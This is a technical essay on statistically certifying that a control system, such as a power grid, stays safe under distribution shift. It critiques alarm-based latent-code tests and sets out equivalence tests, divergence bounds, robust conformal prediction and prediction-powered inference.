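The grid benchmark also departs from the original problem in its choice of context. The encoder receives the state of the generators at the moment the fault ends, which is already part of the trajectory. The load level and the fault's location and duration are external conditions, but the encoder doesn't receive them directly. During a short circuit, generators near the fault can't deliver their full power, so their rotors speed up. The rotor speeds and angles in the first sample therefore reflect how strongly the grid has already responded to the fault.

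This makes the task easier and also changes it. A planner with a load forecast for a data centre that has not been built has no post-fault state to put into the encoder. To get one, the planner would have to wait for a fault or simulate one, and a simulation that has reached the end of the fault needs only a few more seconds of simulated time to determine the outcome. The benchmark is closer to the task of a protection system that tries to predict, just after a fault, whether the generators will stay synchronized.

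Simulating this grid also takes little time. According to *Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment of IEEE 39-Bus System*, all 12,852 runs took 5,840 seconds to generate, or about 0.45 seconds each. The roughly 1,600 runs that an operator needs to detect a violation rate of 12% with 90% probability would take about 12 minutes. Real grids are far larger and can be much slower to simulate, so avoiding simulation may be worthwhile there, but this benchmark does not provide an example of such a case.

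Researchers could, however, run a more relevant experiment, because regenerating the data takes less than two hours. They could record the load level, line, position and duration of each fault and give the encoder those conditions as its context. They could then train it on loads up to 100% of normal and test it on loads from 105% to 120%. The physics would stay the same while the contexts changed, and the distribution of codes within each class could change too. For a fair comparison, the classifier and the trajectory surrogate would need thresholds calibrated on the same baseline runs as the full method.

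## What an alarm, or no alarm, certifies

The absence of an alarm does not support the conclusion that the new domain is stable. Stability is the test's default assumption, so a test with too little data will also end without an alarm.

The gap is large even if the operator knows the outcome of every new run. With 20 runs, α = 10% and β = 10%, the binomial test raises an alarm at five or more violations. If the true violation rate is 20%, twice the tolerance, the system is unstable, but the test raises no alarm 63% of the time. Even 20 runs without a violation would be weak evidence of stability, since a system with a violation rate of 10% produces that result 12% of the time.

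An alarm is also weaker evidence than the test level suggests, because the level only limits how often a safe domain triggers an alarm. Suppose an operator tests each week's contexts separately, and conditions are unstable in one week in twenty. The test detects 90% of the unstable weeks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 weeks, it will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms are right. Drift can also cause an alarm in a test on latent codes, as it did on the spring.

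### Reversing the hypotheses

To obtain evidence of stability, the operator has to swap the hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: p1 ≥ α;
- alternative: p1 < α.

Rejecting this null certifies the new domain as stable, and β now limits the probability of certifying an unstable domain. Statisticians call such tests equivalence tests, or non-inferiority tests when only one direction matters, as here. Drug regulators reverse the null in the same way for generic medicines. The manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs the generic and the original to nearly the same extent, and a trial that fails to find a difference is not enough.

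With the outcomes of 2,000 new runs and both tests at the 10% level, there are three possible verdicts:

| Violations in 2,000 runs | Observed rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 182 or fewer | at most 9.1% | stable |
| 183 to 217 | between 9.1% and 10.9% | neither |
| 218 or more | at least 10.9% | unstable |

The operator can certify stability about 97% of the time if the true rate is 8%, but only about 58% of the time if it is 9%. The smallest sample that can certify stability at this level is 22 runs without a violation, so 20 runs are too few whatever the outcome.

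If the operator has only codes, a reversed test can use the same labelled pools as the calibrated test of Zheng and colleagues, but it needs a different reference. Their reference is equally far from a domain with no violations and a domain at the tolerance, so a test that certified only domains close to it would rarely certify the safest ones. Using the stable pool alone as the reference avoids this, because a domain's distance from it is p1 · D(R0, R1), which grows steadily with the violation rate.

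For the classifier that flags 80% of violating runs and 10% of stable ones, the reversed test only requires counting flagged contexts. If the violation rate were exactly at the tolerance, the classifier would flag 17% of contexts. With 2,000 contexts, the operator can certify stability if the classifier flags at most about 15.9% of them, which corresponds to an estimated violation rate of 8.4%.

This certificate still depends on class-conditional invariance, and if that assumption fails, the operator can now certify an unstable system. Suppose the code in the running example records only whether the load exceeds 1. In the baseline, 15.9% of loads do, and most of them are harmless because they lie between 1 and 1.645. In the new domain, 15% of loads exceed 1, but all of these are data centres at full power with a load of 2. Under class-conditional invariance, that share implies a violation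 rate of 4%, but the true rate is 15%. With 2,000 contexts, the reversed test would certify this system almost every time.

### Certifying from the size of the shift

A different route needs neither an encoder nor class-conditional invariance. Let V again be the set of contexts that lead to a violation. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set, so it is at least as large as the change in the probability of V:

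p1 ≤ p0 + TV(P0, P1).

If p0 is at most 5% and the distance is at most 5%, the new violation rate is at most 10%, whichever contexts the violations occur in. The bound also covers contexts that never occurred in the baseline, since their whole probability counts towards the distance. It assumes only that the system itself has not changed.

The drawback is that the bound assumes every change is as harmful as possible. In the running example, the distance reaches 5% at a mean shift of about 0.125 in either direction, but the system tolerates an upward shift of 0.36 and any downward shift.

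Other measures of the shift are less wasteful when violations are rare. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the baseline, where w is the density ratio used earlier for weighting. It leads to

p1 ≤ p0 + √(χ² · p0 (1 − p0)).

The table compares the largest mean shift an operator could certify in the running example, given exact knowledge of each quantity and p0 = 5%.

| What the operator knows about the shift | Largest certified shift, up or down |
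|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.125 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.23 |
| The full density ratio | 0.36 |

The last row assumes the worst case, in which the violating 5% of baseline contexts are those whose probability has grown most. This assumption is true for an upward shift, so the limit of 0.36 is exact. It is far too pessimistic for a downward shift, but the operator can't know this without using the baseline trajectories to find out which loads are dangerous.

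### Robust conformal prediction

Engineers working on autonomous systems have built a similar allowance for shift into conformal prediction. The ordinary method bounds the next run's score by a high quantile of earlier scores, and the probability that the score stays within this bound is barely higher than the method guarantees. With K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability of δ, the guarantee is 1 − δ, and Lindemann and colleagues note that the actual probability is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1) if the scores vary continuously. With 2,000 calibration runs and δ = 20%, the probability is between 80% and 80.05%, so a slightly unfavourable shift is enough to push it below 80%.

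*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses this for systems that are already running. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay above this height". Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to groups of interacting agents such as drone swarms. The user states a **shift budget** ε, the largest distance between the old and new trajectory distributions that the guarantee has to cover. The method then takes a higher quantile of the calibration scores. If the budget refers to the total variation distance, the bound is the pth smallest of the K scores, where p is

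(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a simulated F-16 aircraft has to stay at or above 60 feet. The trajectories are copies of one flight with random noise added, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the baseline and 3.5 feet in the new domain. A neural network predicts the last five time steps from the first part of each flight, and the score is the predicted safety margin minus the actual margin. With K = 2,000, δ = 20% and ε = 0.142, the robust formula selects the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions with 100 new flights each, only the robust version reached the intended 80% coverage.

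That application requires observing the beginning of each new trajectory, which the operator in the stability problem can't do. But the theorem also works if the score is η, the size of the excursion, and the method then needs only baseline runs and a budget. If the robust bound is no higher than the limit τ, the next run in the new domain is stable with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ set to the tolerance of 10%, a finite bound requires at least 9 baseline runs for a budget of zero, 19 for 5%, and 99 for 9%. If the budget is 10% or more, the bound is infinite regardless of the number of runs.

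This is essentially the earlier bound, p0 + TV ≤ α, with the sampling error of p0 included. Like ordinary conformal prediction, it holds on average over calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a stronger version that holds with high probability for the calibration set the engineers collected. It also uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move a little and a small fraction of scores to move anywhere. If every η may rise by up to 0.02 and a further 3% of runs may change arbitrarily, the large-sample bound for δ = 10% is the 93% quantile of the baseline scores plus 0.02.

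### Why the budget is hard to establish

The operator still has to justify the budget. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues use trajectories from the new domain to estimate the density of the new scores, and set the budget to the distance between that density and the estimated density of the old scores. They do this to validate the method, and suggest that in practice the budget ε can serve as a parameter for adding robustness, as in robust control. This is reasonable for design, but a budget chosen that way does not certify anything about a particular new environment.

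In principle, a bound on the shift of the contexts also bounds the shift of the scores, because a trajectory is a function of its context, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. But such a bound is difficult to get from samples.

One set of contexts whose probability has clearly changed is enough to show that the total variation distance is large. To show that the distance is small, the operator has to rule out a large change in any set. In Ben-David's interleaved example, no interval changes its probability by more than 2 percentage points, yet the distance is 1. Samples alone cannot rule out patterns finer than the spacing of the data, so the operator has to assume that the densities are smooth or have a known form.

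Even a strong assumption leaves only a small margin for the observed shift. Suppose the operator knows that both distributions in the running example are normal with standard deviation 1. With 1,000 contexts from each domain, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.045. To conclude at the 5% level that the true shift is below 0.125 in either direction, the operator must observe a difference of at most 0.05. If the context has hundreds of coordinates, differences in all of them add to the distance, including differences in coordinates that don't matter.

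Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the required budget small. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes the environment. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity and produces synthetic calibration scores for the quantity's current value. The budget only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and real scores.

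They tested this in a simulator where a vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The observable quantity is the obstacles' average sideways speed. They used every other one of ten environments for training. When the vehicle planned its whole route in advance, calibration from a single environment led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic scores without a robust correction led to some. With the correction, the vehicle was almost always safe in all ten environments, and the prediction regions reached their target of 90% coverage.

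This is close to the operator's situation, because the observable quantity is part of the context. However, the method learned from five environments that span most of the range it was tested on, whereas the operator has a single baseline. Rahaman and colleagues also state that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few new trajectories or, if there are none, from the most similar environments seen before. Using similar environments assumes that behaviour changes gradually from one environment to another.

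Another option is to ask how large a shift it would take to break the guarantee. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) do this for prediction models in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*. They search for the smallest change to a dataset that raises the average loss to a given threshold. The change may move data points, reweight them, or both. In the running example, it could double the weight of the violating runs, or move the 5% of loads just below the limit, between 1.28 and 1.645, above it.

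This gives engineers a margin to report and shows them which changes to watch for, but they still need to compare that margin with the actual shift. The margin can also mislead if the baseline contains no violations. Reweighting stable runs can't produce a violation, so the margin against reweighting looks unlimited.

### A bound that uses the latent codes

Testing codes instead of contexts can make the bounded-shift argument less pessimistic. Theorem 3 of Zheng and colleagues does not assume class-conditional invariance. It assumes that a rule ρ predicts the outcome from the code and is wrong for at most a fraction ε0 of runs in the baseline and ε1 in the new domain. The share of codes in the zone where ρ predicts a violation then differs from the true violation rate by at most these fractions. It follows that

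p1 ≤ p0 + TV(new codes, baseline codes) + ε0 + ε1.

The distance between the codes is never larger than the distance between the contexts, and it can be much smaller. If the code in the running example records only whether the load exceeds 1.645, both errors are zero and the distance is |p1 − p0|. The bound then certifies every downward shift and any upward shift up to the true limit of 0.36. With the code u = Φ(x), which discards nothing, the certified limit remains 0.125.

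The weak point is ε1, because it concerns outcomes in the new domain, which the operator does not observe. The operator can estimate ε0 from held-out baseline runs, and the total variation argument then gives ε1 ≤ ε0 + TV(P0, P1), but this bound requires the distance between context distributions that the code was meant to avoid. If physical knowledge bounds ε1, the operator can count predicted violations instead of measuring that distance. For example, with ε1 at most 2% and 2,000 contexts, the reversed test certifies stability at the 10% level if ρ predicts violations for at most about 7.2% of the contexts.

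### What the contexts can reveal

The new contexts can sometimes refute these assumptions, though they cannot confirm them. The first check is whether the new contexts resemble any in the baseline, which is simple to test for a single quantity such as load. If the baseline record holds 1,000 independent loads, a new load from the same distribution exceeds the highest of them with probability 1/1,001, so about two of 2,000 new loads should exceed it. If 40 do, the baseline has no comparable runs for 2% of the new contexts.

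When a context includes many quantities, familiar values can occur in a new combination, such as full data-centre load on a windless evening with a line out of service, so checking the range of each quantity is not enough. The operator can instead measure the distance from each new context to its nearest neighbour in the baseline, and compare it with the same distance for baseline contexts held out of the record. The check should use the raw contexts, since an encoder may give an unfamiliar context an ordinary code. If the share of unfamiliar contexts exceeds α, then by Proposition 1, these data alone cannot support a verdict.

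The operator can also put a number on the earlier check that the new codes are a mixture of R0 and R1. The **mixture residual** is the smallest distance between the new codes and any such mixture:

min over q of D(new codes, (1 − q) R0 + q R1), for q between 0 and 1.

To set a threshold, the operator simulates batches from the best-fitting mixture and computes the residual of each. Zheng and colleagues calculate both the residual and the drift on the spring, but their algorithm does not include the residual calculation.

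In the running example, suppose the code records whether the load is below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. All violating runs are in the top group, so in any mixture of R0 and R1, 41% of the loads below 1 lie between 0 and 1, as in the baseline. A shift of +0.36 raises this share to 51%, a change that is easy to detect with 500 contexts. The operator then knows that class-conditional invariance has failed and that no alarm or certificate that relies on this invariance can be trusted. A shift of −1 also produces a large residual, so a large residual alone is not a sign of instability.

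Drift along the line between R0 and R1 leaves no residual. Take the earlier new domain, where 15% of loads are data centres at a load of 2, and suppose the other loads are split between the two lower groups in the same proportion as in the baseline. The new codes are then exactly a mixture with q = 4%, so they pass the check even though the true violation rate is 15%. This kind of drift leads to a false certificate, and no test on the codes can detect it.

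### Changes that the contexts do not show

All the methods so far assume that the system responds to a given context as it did before. The spring that Zheng and colleagues simulated has mass 1, damping 1 and stiffness 2, so a sinusoidal force at the most effective frequency moves it by up to 0.76 units per unit of force. If wear halves the damping, this rises to 1.44 units. Some forces that were harmless now cause violations, but the distribution of forces hasn't changed, so a test of the contexts can't detect the problem.

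Conditions left out of the recorded context have the same effect. Suppose the limit in the running example is 1.645 in cool weather but 1 in hot weather, and nobody records the temperature. If the baseline was cool and the new period is hot, the violation rate rises from 5% to 15.9% without any change in the loads. The wind in the drone experiment and the protection settings of data centres are real examples. The total variation bound also fails here because it covers only changes in the recorded contexts.

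Dependence between contexts is at least visible in the data, but the tests do not account for it. Suppose an operator collects 2,000 consecutive hourly contexts, about 83 days' worth, and the correlation between violations is 0.9 for neighbouring hours and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further hour. The observed violation rate is then only as precise as one from about 105 independent runs. If the true rate is 10%, an operator who applies the rule of 182 violations would certify the system almost 40% of the time instead of 10%. False alarms become about as frequent. Treating each day or week as a single observation reduces the problem but leaves far fewer observations. It also doesn't help if the period is unrepresentative, such as when summer data are used to assess the following winter.

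### What a few new trajectories add

A small number of new runs can replace most of these assumptions. The simplest approach is to run a random sample of the new contexts and count violations. With 100 runs, five or fewer violations certify stability at the 10% level. A sample meets this threshold about 98% of the time if the true violation rate is 2%, and 62% of the time if it is 5%.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) presents the same calculation in a different form. After k failures in N runs from the deployment distribution, it assigns the probability of safe operation a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For k = 5 and N = 100, this gives a 94% probability that the failure rate is below 10%. That figure agrees exactly with the binomial count when read as a confidence level, but reading it as a probability about the system itself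 also requires a prior.

If a predictor is available, prediction-powered inference, described earlier, can make the estimate more precise:

estimated p1 = share of all contexts flagged + (share of new runs with a violation − share of new runs flagged).

Suppose the predictor flags 6% of 2,000 contexts. A random sample of 100 new runs contains seven violations, and the predictor flagged six of the 100 runs. The predicted rate in the sample is therefore one percentage point too low, and adding that point to the original 6% gives an estimate of 7%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the predictor is, and it doesn't require overlapping support or class-conditional invariance.

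A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise. The table gives the standard error for a true rate of 5%, with 100 new runs and 2,000 other contexts.

| Violating runs flagged | Stable runs flagged | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| direct count, no predictor | | 2.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 1.0 |

The classifier used in the earlier examples would make the estimate worse than a direct count. With the best predictor in the table, 100 runs are about as informative as 490 without it. An operator who doubts the predictor can multiply its flags by a factor between 0 and 1 in both places. A factor of 0 gives the direct count.

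New runs could also help check the latent test. Zheng and colleagues mention bounding the drift with a small labelled sample as future work. Drift will be hardest to measure in the violating class, because 100 runs at a violation rate of 8% contain only about eight violations.

Simulated runs can show how the modelled system responds to unfamiliar contexts, which resolves the ambiguity in Proposition 1 if the model is accurate in those contexts. But the simulator still uses the old damping and leaves out the unrecorded temperature, so only real runs can reveal that the system itself has changed.
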